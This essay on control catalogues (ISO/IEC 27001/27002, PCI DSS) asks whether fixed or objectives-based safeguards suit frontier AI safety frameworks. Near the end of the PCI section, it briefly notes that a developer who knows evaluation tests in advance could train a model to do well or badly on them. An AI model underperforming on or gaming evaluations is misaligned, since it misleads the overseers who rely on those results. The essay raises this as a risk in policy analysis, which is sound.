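# Suggested controls or fixed thresholds: does the ISO/IEC 27002 model suit frontier AI safety frameworks?

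## Two ways to write a list of safeguards

In information security, a control is a measure that changes a risk, such as a lock on a server room, a filter on incoming email, or a rule about who may read which files. Organisations can write the same control in two different ways. To protect staff accounts, one company's policy might read "passwords have at least 12 characters", while another's might read "attackers cannot guess credentials".

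An administrator can turn the 12-character rule into a software setting in a minute, and any two auditors who look at that setting will agree on whether it complies. But the rule allows "password1234", which has exactly 12 characters, and it doesn't help a company whose staff log in with fingerprints. The sentence about attackers covers both cases. However, somebody has to decide which attackers count, how many guesses they get and what evidence would show that they fail, and two competent auditors may well disagree on these points.

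A control objective is the result that a control or group of controls should achieve, such as "attackers cannot guess credentials". Text is prescriptive if it sets the specific test, number or measure in advance, and objectives-based if it sets the result and leaves the means to the organisation. A control catalogue is a published list of controls, which organisations either choose from or must apply. ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard for information security, is a catalogue from which an organisation selects controls to address the risks it has assessed. Developers of the most advanced AI now publish their own lists of safeguards and face the same choice between prescriptive and objectives-based text, but their technology changes much faster than passwords do.

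### What a frontier safety framework contains

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models, such as the risk that a model helps someone develop biological weapons or carry out advanced cyberattacks. In a typical framework, the developer describes the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards, commits to testing for them, sets out what it will do if it finds them, and promises to pause if it cannot do those things. Sixteen companies committed to policies of this kind at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

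The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares several ways to set the point at which such a policy takes effect. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and size of a harm, with size measured in deaths or economic damage. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A capability threshold describes a level of model ability at which the danger becomes unacceptable without stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

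Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate the level of risk reliably. Frontier AI lacks aviation's long record of flights and good understanding of how aircraft fail. Capabilities are easier to test, though test results give little indication of who will use the model or in what setting. By early 2025 most developers had settled on capability thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum considers a workable compromise between risk thresholds and the cruder method of counting the computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act uses training computation as a first filter, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The figure is simple to check, but better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation. Compute is a proxy for capability, as Schuett and colleagues point out, and capability is only a proxy for risk.

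A framework has three layers. The threshold sets when to act. The evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, shows whether the threshold has been reached. The safeguard is what the developer then does to the model, its users or its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). A developer can prescribe each layer or leave it to judgement, and can choose differently for each. Apart from the EU figure, the examples below are invented.

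| Layer | Prescribed | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: when to act | Training took more than 10²⁵ operations | The model could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon |
| Evaluation: how one knows | A named set of 200 questions with a pass mark of 80% | Whatever tests the developer can defend as showing the model at full strength |
| Safeguard: what the developer does | Two named employees approve every copy of the weights | Criminal groups cannot steal the weights |

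The layers depend on each other. An exact threshold does little if the developer can choose any test to decide whether a model has reached it. Evaluation is also hard to do well. A model often performs much better when testers give it tools, better prompts or extra training (known as elicitation), so careless testing can make a dangerous model look harmless. In every case, someone then has to check the result, and it matters a good deal whether that is the developer's own staff, an outside evaluator or a regulator.

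### Rules and principles

Scholars of regulation have argued about this choice for decades, mostly with banks, factories and roads in mind. They call prescriptive text "rules", and their terms "principles", "standards" and "goals" all roughly mean objectives-based text.

*Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a review for the British government, begins with the example of driving on a motorway. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour tells drivers in advance what they may do, whereas a duty to drive no faster than is prudent leaves them to judge the right speed and find out afterwards whether the police agree. Firms like fixed rules because they can invest without fear that the regulator will later object. Under a duty to be prudent, nervous firms may avoid good activities or spend far more on reducing a risk than the reduction is worth.

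Black (2008) argues in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* that precise rules provide less certainty than lawyers tend to believe. Black writes one duty of a financial firm in three ways. The "bright line" version requires the firm to execute all trades of under 10,000 securities within one business day. The principle requires it to pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly. The third version keeps the one-day deadline but defines "customer" and "order" and lists the circumstances in which the deadline applies. The bright line is simple, but some customers would do better if the firm took longer, and a firm can avoid the rule by bundling small orders into big ones. The third version can fit the rule's purpose more closely, but every added condition creates gaps and inconsistencies, and past a certain point nobody is sure how the rule applies. For Black,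 certainty comes from a shared understanding among regulator, firm and tribunal of what the words mean. Financial supervisors and banks can develop that understanding of "fairly" over years of dealing with each other. Frontier AI is too new for this to have happened, which counts against loose wording in that field.

The clearest advantage of prescriptive text is that compliance is easier to check. An inspector only has to establish whether the firm followed the rule, and sometimes a device can do this, as a speed camera does for speed limits. To enforce a goal, an inspector has to investigate each firm's circumstances, which costs more and requires better-trained staff. Often nobody can measure the goal directly, so people use a proxy, and whoever picks the proxy has a large say in what the goal means. Decker warns of a quiet form of regulatory capture, in which the regulator comes to rely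 on the industry's own experts to define compliance.

Rules that are easy to check are also easy to game. A firm that knows exactly what the inspector will look at can pass the inspection without serving the rule's purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example. Regulators respond by adding rules to close the gaps, and clever firms use the new rules to find the gaps that remain. Honest staff can also lose sight of what the rules are for. The presidential inquiry into the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the regulatory system had produced "rule-following automatons".

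Principles can cover misconduct that no drafter foresaw. Five Citigroup traders in London built a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days but broke no specific rule. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) still fined the bank £4 million, and took back £9.96 million of profit, for breaching two general principles about care and risk management. Black notes that the FSA could not have acted if the rulebook had held only specific rules.

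Text about results doesn't always have this strength, though. A numerical target specifies a result, and British hospitals became expert at gaming theirs. A pass mark on an AI evaluation looks like a statement about outcomes, but it is as prescriptive as a 12-character password requirement and can be gamed in the same ways. Open wording doesn't guarantee a good result either. Decker reports the argument that goals-based building regulation contributed to New Zealand's "leaky buildings" crisis, which affected some 42,000 homes at a cost of $11.3 billion.

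Rules also become outdated, because drafters write for the technology of the day and replacing the text is slow. Decker quotes figures that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave in 1995 for the US Environmental Protection Agency: more than a year and a half to prepare a rule, another half year to receive public comments, and sixteen months to analyse them and issue the rule. The total is well over three years, which is a very long time in frontier AI. A principle lasts longer because people can reinterpret it without reopening the text, although this freedom extends to those being regulated as well as to the regulator.

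To write a good rule, the drafter must know which behaviour would reduce the risk. A principle leaves the company to work that out, and the company usually knows more than the drafter. It also shifts some of the responsibility to the company, so the approach depends on whether the company deserves that trust.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) presented itself as a model of principles-based regulation. Its supervisors checked that banks had proper structures and procedures, and left business decisions to management. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, describes how thin this supervision could be. The FSA's plan for Northern Rock, a bank that later failed, called for "close and continuous" monitoring, but the actual monitoring was remote and occasional. After the crisis the FSA kept its eleven principles and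 changed nearly everything about how it applied them. It increased its supervisory staff by 30 per cent and began to question the banks' own judgements. It also interviewed 332 candidates for senior posts at financial firms in about fifteen months, and turned down 25. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, remarked that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA was lax and then strict under the same eleven principles, so the text of a framework is weak evidence of how strictly anyone applies it.

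### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues apply this theory to frontier AI. They make the choice separately for each requirement, rather than once for the whole regime. For each one, they ask how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows which behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far companies' incentives match the public's. Who should fill in the detail is a separate question, which depends on who has the expertise, how often the text will need updating, and whether anyone can oversee the body that writes it.

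They then work through nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper, and the answers differ. Rules on what developers must report about their models can be quite specific already, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to hold back. Security sits in the middle: the details are complex, but national security agencies have long experience of serious attackers. Capability thresholds and evaluations should stay abstract, in their view, since the science is young and experts disagree about which safeguards suit which capabilities. (Anthropic modelled its early safety levels on the US biosafety levels for laboratories, which go as far as where to put the sinks for handwashing.)

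Their overall advice is that governments should require developers to follow high-level principles, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level, and ensure that regulators and independent third parties watch closely how developers do so, perhaps with regulators permanently in the companies' offices. Governments should also urgently build up regulators' expertise. As good practice emerges, the regime should move towards rules. US nuclear regulation went the other way, from detailed rules towards principles, but there the government started out knowing more than the industry, whereas AI developers know more than governments.

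The advice rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if any of them fails. Four concern the state of knowledge: the risks are poorly understood and change quickly; many safety practices are still new; developers are best placed to invent better ones; and regulators lack expertise and information. The fifth is that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which Schuett and colleagues admit is an argument both for and against more rules. A company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle will also look for loopholes in a rule. The sixth is that developers are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty.

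The advice depends most on the remaining assumption, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules themselves. This is plausible, since a person who could not design a bridge may still spot a bad argument that the bridge is safe. But Schuett and colleagues also hold that a developer's own employees are uniquely placed to draw out what their model can do. If so, an outside judge of an evaluation depends heavily on the people being judged, and evaluation is the layer where an unnoticed failure does the most damage. Northern Rock's regulator had broad principles and the power to enforce them, but these were not enough without supervisors who looked at what the bank was doing. The three parts of the advice therefore work only together. If a government adopts the principles but delays the oversight, developers are in practice left to judge their own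 work.

### What it means to survive fast change

A framework should count as having survived fast change only if its text still applies to the technology in use, it still triggers action when the risk rises, and an outsider can still check whether the company has followed it. A framework can stay on a company's website for years without meeting these conditions.

The two password examples fail in different ways. If a company replaces passwords with fingerprints, the 12-character rule no longer applies to anything. If the company keeps its passwords but attackers get much faster computers, the rule still applies and an auditor can still confirm that everyone complies. But 12 characters may no longer be enough, and nothing in the rule would prompt anyone to act. This second failure is more dangerous because the company still appears secure to outsiders. The objective "Attackers cannot guess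 credentials" remains relevant in both situations, but it is harder to check. A company can keep declaring it met long after it has stopped gathering evidence that would convince an outsider.

A company that revises its framework to replace an outdated test with a harder one keeps the framework useful. But if it loosens a threshold just as a model is about to cross it, the new text may be up to date, yet the old threshold has failed to trigger action in the situation it was written for.

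## ISO/IEC 27002: suggested controls chosen after a risk assessment

In the early 1990s the oil company Shell gave its internal security manual to a British government project. BT, Marks and Spencer, Midland Bank and Unilever were among the firms that worked with Shell on a general code of practice, according to Stacey (2000), in *Toward Standardization of Information Security*. BSI, Britain's national standards body, published the code in February 1995 as BS 7799, *Information security management*. This ancestor of ISO/IEC 27002 had about 127 controls in ten sections.

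The drafters put a key symbol in the margin beside ten controls they thought especially important. These "key controls" included a written security policy, staff training, virus protection, business continuity planning and checks on the copying of proprietary software. Companies and academics objected, and BSI dropped the symbol in a revision prepared in 1998 and published in May 1999. From then on, users had to work out from their own risks which controls mattered most. In September 2000, Stacey still presented the ten as the core of a successful security programme.

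*Code of Practice* (Kwok and Longley, 1997) shows why people liked having a list. It addressed newly appointed security officers, who often had little support from their superiors. Such an officer could use a published standard to warn reluctant managers that the company fell short of it. Kwok and Longley advised measuring the company against the standard first, using software that turned the text into checklists. They described this step as replacing, or at least postponing, the usual risk analysis, which they expected only where the company needed more than "baseline" security. The international standards later put the risk assessment first.

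### From shared objectives to single purposes

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted the British code in 2000 as ISO/IEC 17799 and renumbered it ISO/IEC 27002 in 2007. Saint-Germain's *Information Security Management Best Practice Based on ISO/IEC 17799* gives the figures for the 2000 edition.

| Edition | Controls | Statement of what the controls are for |
|---|---|---|
| BS 7799 (1995) | About 127, ten of them "key" | An objective at the head of each section |
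| ISO/IEC 17799 (2000) | 127 | 36 control objectives |
| Second international edition (2005) | 133 | 39 control objectives |
| ISO/IEC 27002 (2013) | 114 | 35 control objectives |
| ISO/IEC 27002 (2022) | 93 | A separate purpose for each control |

The 39 control objectives often attributed to ISO/IEC 27002 come from its 2005 edition. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2013) has 35, each heading a group of controls. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), sorts its controls into four themes (organisational, people, physical and technological) and has no objectives for groups of controls.

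The control on segregation of duties, which prevents one person from, say, both making and approving a sensitive change, shows what changed between the 2013 and 2022 editions. In 2013 it was one of five controls in a group called "Internal organization", which had a single broad objective about setting up a framework for managing security. The 2022 text, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022), gives the control its own purpose, which is to reduce "the risk of fraud, error and bypassing of information security controls". A company that wants to use a different measure now knows what that measure has to achieve.

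Other purposes are less helpful. The stated purpose of the control on contact with special interest groups is to ensure an appropriate flow of information about security, which adds hardly anything to the control itself. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27002*, a commentary from Gary Hinson's consultancy, calls the new purposes "watered-down and often self-serving". Under the old layout, managers could first decide whether they accepted an objective, then treat the controls beneath it as examples of how to meet it. Now each purpose comes after its control, so the reader sees the measure before the reason for it. The commentary also criticises a "subtle presumption" that every organisation should adopt most of the list. The 2022 drafters did counter that presumption in one respect, by changing the heading "Selecting controls" to "Determining controls". An organisation is supposed to work out which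 controls it needs, using the catalogue as only one source.

### The procedure in ISO/IEC 27001

The obligations are in a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27001, which sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to manage its security. The current text, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), shares its main title with ISO/IEC 27002. The procedure in ISO/IEC 27001 is as follows.

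1. The organisation sets its risk criteria, including how much risk it will accept.
2. It assesses its risks. It identifies how information could leak, become corrupted or become unavailable, and names an owner for each risk. It then estimates the consequences and the realistic likelihood, and compares the result with its criteria.
3. It decides how to treat the risks, for example by avoiding them, sharing them with another party or adding controls. The controls can come from any source, including the organisation's own design.
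4. It compares its controls with Annex A, a list at the back of the standard that restates the 93 controls of ISO/IEC 27002 in a sentence or two each. The aim is to catch any necessary control that it has overlooked.
5. It writes a Statement of Applicability. This document lists the necessary controls, the reason for each and whether it is in operation, and gives a reason for leaving out any Annex A control.
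6. The risk owners approve the treatment plan and accept the risk that remains, known as residual risk.
7. The organisation audits itself at planned intervals, and top management reviews the results. If it wants a certificate, an outside certification body audits it too.

An organisation that claims to conform must carry out every part of this procedure except the outside audit. It may leave out any Annex A control that it doesn't need, as long as it can explain why. The wording makes this slightly unclear, because the annex is labelled "normative" and uses "shall" where ISO/IEC 27002 uses "should". Hinson (2025), in *Smarten-up your ISO 27001 SoA with custom controls*, argues that the annex must be a reminder, since a compulsory list would contradict the step in which organisations determine their own controls. The standard's notes support this reading by calling Annex A "a list of possible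 information security controls".

The standard therefore prescribes the procedure and leaves most of the substance to the organisation. It sets no level of acceptable risk. The organisation must find out what customers, regulators and other interested parties require, but it also decides which of those requirements the management system will address. This is tolerable in ordinary information security, because a company that accepts too much risk bears much of the loss itself, and contracts and privacy law deal with some of the rest. A frontier AI developer that accepted a small risk of helping someone build a biological weapon would do so on behalf of millions of people who had no say. ISO/IEC 42001 already borrows the design for organisations that build or use AI. Anyone who does the same has to decide whether the developer should still set the acceptable level of risk alone.

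### Rejecting a listed control

Suppose a payroll company has six staff, and its only engineer writes, reviews and releases the code. A faulty or dishonest change could send clients' wages to the wrong accounts. ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't require any particular scoring method, but this company scores each risk by multiplying likelihood by harm, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and accepts scores up to 6. It rates this risk at 3 for likelihood and 5 for harm, which makes 15, so it has to act.

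When the company compares its plans with Annex A, it finds that control 5.3 requires it to segregate conflicting duties. It can't do this for code without a second engineer, whom it can't afford. For small organisations that have this difficulty, ISO/IEC 27002 suggests monitoring, audit trails and management supervision instead. So the company has its hosting provider record every code change in a log that the engineer can't edit. Each Friday the director compares the log with the work that clients asked for, and the bank holds the first payment to any new account until the director has finished. A bad change is still as likely, but most of the money would be recoverable, so the company lowers the harm score to 2. The new total is 6, which is just acceptable.

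| Control | Status | Justification in the Statement of Applicability |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 Segregation of duties | Excluded, replaced by C1 | With one engineer, the company cannot separate writing, reviewing and releasing code |
| C1 Log, weekly review and payment hold (the company's own) | In operation | Reduces the risk of misdirected wages from 15 to 6 |

Some risk remains, since the engineer could still divert money to an account already on file. The director, who owns this risk, signs to accept it. The company could instead have marked control 5.3 as applicable and described the substitute as its way of meeting that control. SecAware's *Philosophical phriday* (2024) recommends the stricter practice of marking an Annex A control "applicable" only if the organisation's control matches its wording, and otherwise "inapplicable" or "replaced by custom control".

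An auditor can easily ask for the log and the director's notes from the last ten Fridays, but judging whether the harm score belongs at 2 is much harder. Hinson, who sells advice on custom controls, similarly says that an auditor can test objectively whether a control matches its description, but that whether it reduces the risk enough is subjective.

Hinson's example shows how an organisation could exploit this. Under control 5.1, managers define, approve and publish security policies, staff receive and acknowledge them, and the organisation reviews them at planned intervals and after significant changes. Hinson counts seven points on which a company could fail an audit, and suggests replacing the control with one sentence to the effect that the policies are available on the company intranet. Hinson adds that the company may still do the other things and should keep evidence of how it chose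 the control. But the replacement is simpler to audit mainly because it requires less. A policy that nobody has read or updated for five years would satisfy it. Companies that write their own controls can write easy ones, and only a close review of the risk assessment would reveal this.

Sophos, a British security company, excludes only one of the 93 Annex A controls in its *Statement of Applicability* (2024). It leaves out the control on outsourced development because it doesn't outsource development. The document's legend lists "results of risk assessment" as a possible reason for including a control, but Sophos doesn't give that reason for any of the 93. It cites legal requirements for six and business requirements for the rest.

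One published document can't show what most companies do, and Sophos may keep a fuller risk assessment in its private files, but the document does fit the complaint that organisations treat the list as a set of expectations. The controls are also so general that few companies could honestly exclude many of them. For example, the cryptography control calls for defining and implementing rules for the effective use of cryptography, but doesn't specify an algorithm or key length. Organisations usually choose how to carry out a control, and how thoroughly, rather than whether to adopt it, and a bare "yes" in a Statement of Applicability doesn't show what they chose.

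### What a certificate covers

An organisation cannot be certified against ISO/IEC 27002 alone, because the standard consists of recommendations and an assessor cannot fail an organisation for ignoring them. BS 7799 had the same problem until February 1998, when BSI published a second part that specified the management system. That part became ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005. It gives the assessor a procedure to check and a list of controls the organisation has committed to.

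Certification has two stages. Auditors first review the documents, including the Statement of Applicability, then look for evidence that the system works in practice, examining a sample of the applicable controls. Colleagues who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. Auditors return at least once a year, and the organisation must renew the certificate every three years.

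The certificate shows that a management system met the standard within a stated scope, which may be a single office or business unit. It doesn't cover the rest of the company or any product. The organisation sets its own risk criteria, so the certificate doesn't show that an outsider would find the remaining risk acceptable. According to its introduction, the standard helps people assess whether an organisation can meet "the organization's own information security requirements". Two certified companies may therefore protect the same kind of data very differently. A customer who needs to know that a particular measure is in place is better served by a standard like the payment card industry's PCI DSS, which fixes most of its requirements.

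An ISO/IEC 27001 audit can go further than Britain's bank supervisors did before 2008, because auditors test some controls. But the organisation still makes the largest decision, which is how much risk to accept. ISO/IEC 27002 warns that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect. It also notes that a security policy can only keep a risk at its current level, and that complying with the policy can change the risk.

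### Does certification reduce breaches?

Researchers have barely studied this question, and the most confident answer comes from PECB, which sells certification services, in *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*. The absence of certified companies from a short list of breaches is very weak evidence that certification works, because few companies were certified. By PECB's own figures, only about 24,000 companies in the world held a certificate in 2014. If certification had no effect and one in a hundred of the companies large enough to suffer a headline breach were certified, a list of 40 breaches would still contain no certified company about two times in three. Even if one in twenty were certified, this would happen about one time in eight.

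A thesis by Pandey compares certified and non-certified organisations across 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. It identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the most important areas for preventing breaches. This may help a company decide which areas to assess first. However, the sample contains only breaches, so it can't show how often certified organisations avoid them.

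Mirtsch et al. (2021) surveyed 125 German companies certified to ISO/IEC 27001 about their motives for adopting the standard, the obstacles they met and the effects they noticed. The results are self-reported, and there is no comparison group because the survey included no uncertified companies.

Studies of share prices measure something that companies don't report themselves, but their findings conflict. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* looked at 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification and found that share prices rose by more than the market would predict. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) looked at 76 certifications between 2001 and 2018 and found a significant fall. It also found a significant rise after 145 awards under Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme with a short list of technical requirements.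 Investors may have preferred the fixed list, but the two groups of companies probably differed in many other ways. Share prices also reflect what investors expect, and investors know little about a company's security.

A better study would follow similar companies before and after some of them became certified, and count the breaches within the certified scope. Its results could still be biased in either direction. Careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, which would make certification look more effective than it is. Companies also tend to invest in security after an attack, and those with good monitoring discover breaches that others miss, both of which would make certification look less effective. On current evidence, certification might prevent many breaches or hardly any. An AI developer that copies the ISO design can therefore cite its wide use, but not a record of preventing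 harm.

### Eight years between editions

Supporters of the design argue that its openness keeps it relevant as technology changes. This matters because the catalogue itself changes slowly. The last three editions came out a little over eight years apart. Security Magazine reports that the latest review began in March 2018 and produced a draft in January 2021, and the final text came out in February 2022. ISO/IEC 27001 adopted the new list that October, and certified organisations had until the end of October 2025 to move to it, more than seven and a half years after the review began.

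ISO/IEC 27002's controls are worded so generally that they seldom become obsolete. The 2022 edition mostly merged and updated the existing controls, reducing their number from 114 to 93. BSI's *What's new about ISO/IEC 27002:2022?* attributes the drop partly to the removal of controls that no longer reflected best practice, but Sophos's Statement of Applicability lists the old control numbers beside the new ones, and all 114 appear.

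More specific advice didn't last as long. The 1995 code recommended key locks for personal computers that processed sensitive data. Two years later, Kwok and Longley found that parts of the code seemed to be written for a large computer centre, and that its advice on classifying assets was very hard to apply to laptops and scattered files.

The catalogue has been slow to cover new risks. Eleven of the 93 controls in the 2022 edition are new, including those on cloud services, threat intelligence and preventing data leaks. Amazon began renting out computing over the internet in 2006, so for sixteen years a company that moved its customer records to such a service could check its controls against the catalogue and find nothing there specifically about the cloud, though the controls on suppliers covered part of the risk. ISO and IEC did publish a separate standard for cloud services in 2015.

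Companies were free to add their own cloud controls from the first day, and ISO/IEC 27001 required them to reassess their risks when significant changes occurred, but a careless company could decide that moving to the cloud wasn't significant. The comparison with Annex A is meant to show an organisation what it has overlooked, but it can't do this for the newest risks when the list is eight years old. For those risks, the standard depends entirely on the quality of the organisation's own risk assessment.

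## PCI DSS: fixed requirements with an objectives route added

A shop that takes card payments has to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It can't simply choose security controls to suit its own risk assessment, as it could under ISO/IEC 27001. Card companies including Mastercard and American Express maintain the standard through a joint body, the PCI Security Standards Council. The standard covers every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data, and any that could affect the security of that data, so it also applies to banks, payment processors and some web hosts.

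The card companies impose PCI DSS on banks by contract rather than by law, and the bank that handles a shop's card payments imposes it on the shop. The council publishes no scale of penalties, but Park and Hastings cite industry estimates of $5,000 to $100,000 a month in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025).

The PCI Security Standards Council's current *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) has 12 main requirements, each divided into many detailed ones. Some of these are exact. A company must lock an account after at most ten failed logins, and keep it locked for 30 minutes or until it has confirmed who the user is. Shops must not keep a card's three- or four-digit security code after the payment has gone through, even encrypted. A company can skip a requirement that doesn't apply to it, such as the rules on stored card numbers if it stores none, but it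 can't skip one because it considers the risk small.

The council publishes a test beside each requirement. The test for the lockout rule is to inspect the system settings. A company's bank or the card companies determine whether it fills in a self-assessment questionnaire or undergoes a full assessment, usually by a Qualified Security Assessor from an outside firm. The assessor examines documents and settings, watches staff at work and interviews them. A control that the company has planned but not yet installed counts as missing.

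### The two routes in version 4.0

Until version 4.0 came out in March 2022, a company that couldn't follow a requirement had only one alternative, a compensating control. The company needed a genuine technical or business obstacle, such as an old system that nobody could update, and had to show that another measure dealt with the risk. This option still exists within what the council now calls the defined approach, in which the company follows the written requirement and the assessor follows the written test.

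Version 4.0 added the customized approach, for companies that could follow a requirement but prefer to do something else. Most requirements now come with a stated objective, and the company may meet that objective by its own means. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Is the Customized Approach Right for Your Organization*, companies had asked for more freedom to use new technologies, which often didn't fit the traditional method. Goodspeed (2022), in *PCI DSS v4.0*, sets out the work involved:

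1. The company writes a controls matrix, which describes each of its own controls and explains how it meets the objective.
2. It carries out a targeted risk analysis to show that the control protects card data at least as well as the written requirement would. Senior management must approve this evidence, and the company must repeat the analysis at least once a year.
3. It tests the control, records the results and explains how it will keep the control working.
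4. The assessor studies all this and designs tests for that particular control, since the standard doesn't supply any.
5. The assessor carries out the tests, decides whether the control meets the objective, and documents the reasoning.

The second step is much stricter than its equivalent in ISO/IEC 27001, where the organisation decides how much risk to accept. In PCI DSS, the written requirement sets the level of protection that the company has to match. The objectives route therefore depends on the prescriptive text it replaces. An AI developer could use the same arrangement only for risks that already have an agreed baseline safeguard, and many frontier AI risks don't have one.

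Companies that assess themselves by questionnaire can't use the customized approach unless they hire an assessor. Banks and card companies can restrict its use further. The council intends it for organisations with mature risk management, such as those with a dedicated risk department, and warns that a company that needs an assessor's help to design a control is probably a poor candidate.

Several requirements have no customized option, including the ban on keeping security codes, PINs and full magnetic-stripe data after a payment, and the rule that an approved outside firm must scan the company's internet-facing systems every three months. These exclusions are easy to defend, because not storing PINs is safer than any protection for stored ones, and a company that replaced the outside scan with its own would lose the independent check.

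### One password rule, both ways

Requirement 8.3.6, a real version of the 12-character rule, says passwords must have at least 12 characters, or eight on systems that can't handle 12, and must contain both letters and digits. "password1234" meets this requirement, though it is easy to guess. The objective is to stop attackers from finding a password by trying huge numbers of guesses, either at the login page or against a stolen password file.

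A retailer could use software to give each employee a passphrase of six words picked at random from a list of 7,776. There are about 2.2 × 10²³ possible phrases, nearly 70 times the number of 12-character strings of letters and digits (62¹², or about 3.2 × 10²¹). The phrases would be very hard to guess, but they would break the written rule because they contain no digits.

| | Defined approach | Customized approach |
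|---|---|---|
| What the retailer does | Sets its login software to require 12 characters with letters and digits | Keeps the six-word phrases and shows that attackers can't guess them |
| Evidence | The system settings | Controls matrix, risk analysis, the retailer's own test results and a monitoring plan |
| What the assessor does | Checks the settings | Designs tests, such as checking that the choice of words is random and that staff can't substitute their own |
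| A likely failure | Staff choose "password1234" | The assessor misses a flaw in the software that picks the words |

The retailer could avoid nearly all this work by adding a "1" to the end of every phrase. That would barely improve security, but the phrases would then meet the written requirement. The customized approach is worth the extra work only when a requirement prevents something the company badly wants to do.

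The fixed number also became outdated. Version 3.2.1, published in 2018, required passwords of only seven characters. An attacker who had stolen a password file and could test ten billion guesses a second would try every seven-character combination of letters and digits in about six minutes. Trying every 12-character combination would take around 10,000 years. The council raised the minimum to 12 in March 2022 but gave companies until 31 March 2025 to comply. Companies could therefore still pass with seven-character passwords for three years after the council had concluded they were too short. Under the objective, an assessor who calculated how quickly such passwords could be guessed would have rejected them earlier.

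Advice on periodic password changes has reversed. Under requirement 8.3.9, users must change a password every 90 days if it is the only login check, so that a thief has less time to use it. But people forced to change passwords regularly tend to pick weak ones and alter them predictably, and the US standards agency NIST has advised against routine changes since 2017. The 2024 text keeps the 90-day rule but allows an alternative: software that decides in real time whether to grant access, based on signs such as the device and location. The objective, that nobody can keep using a stolen password indefinitely without detection, makes sense under both the old advice and the new.

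### What the objectives route demands

There appears to be no public count of companies using the customized approach, and no reliable figure for its cost. The nearest evidence concerns compensating controls under the previous version. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024), which draws on formal assessments, found that 15.9% of organisations used one in 2023 for the requirement on secure software, up from 2.9% a year earlier. The figure was 1.6% for each of the requirements on firewalls, stored data and malware. Companies seldom used compensating controls, but these were allowed only when an obstacle prevented a company from meeting a requirement as written. The figures therefore don't show how many companies will choose the customized approach, which requires no such obstacle.

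*More Flexibility, More Security* (2026), by the security firm usd, which carries out PCI assessments, describes one client that used the customized approach for the requirement to stop staff from copying card numbers while working remotely. The client and its advisers built controlled remote access with defined approval steps. The auditors read the controls matrix, the risk analysis and reports of simulated attacks, then wrote and ran tests for each control. The firm, which sells this kind of work, recommends starting early because the documentation and testing take so much effort, but it gives no figure for the cost.

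The case needed two assessors, one to advise on the controls and another to judge them. The council forbids assessors to examine controls they helped design, but Goodspeed explains that a colleague from the same firm may do so if the firm keeps the two roles separate. The second assessor may then have to fail a colleague's design even though the client's fees pay them both.

Assessors also need different skills. Anyone can confirm that a setting reads "12", but to judge the six-word phrases an assessor has to understand how attackers guess passwords and how random number generators fail. The company and the assessor should agree in advance that the control meets the objective, and the company should understand the tests it will face. This prevents misunderstandings, and does little harm when the test is whether staff can copy a file. Knowing the tests in advance would be riskier in an AI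 evaluation, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them.

Even an established profession of assessors has taken years to learn the new route. In June 2026, more than four years after version 4.0 appeared, the PCI Security Standards Council issued further guidance with completed examples. The council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* describes the two options as "often misunderstood". Black argues that certainty comes from a shared understanding of the words, and that understanding was slow to develop here even with a detailed requirement printed beside each objective.

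### Do companies follow the fixed requirements?

Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) put full compliance with PCI DSS at 27.9%, down from about 55% in 2016. Park and Hastings cite later Verizon figures of 43.4% for 2020, 32.4% for 2022 and 14.3% for 2023, and attribute the 2023 drop to companies preparing for version 4.0.

These figures come from interim assessments, which take place some months before the annual one, so they show how many companies keep every control working between inspections. A company fails if it lacks a single control, and in 2023 organisations lacked only 2.4% to 5.8% of the controls under each of the first six main requirements. The samples seem small. The percentages fit whole numbers out of 34 organisations in 2022 and 63 in 2023, which would mean that the fall from 32.4% to 14.3% was from 11 companies in 34 to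 9 in 63.

Verizon describes many organisations as taking a "fire and forget" approach, in which they install a control and don't check between inspections whether it keeps working. They found the requirement for regular security testing the hardest to sustain. Prescriptive requirements made it easy to see which controls were missing, but didn't make companies care whether the controls worked.

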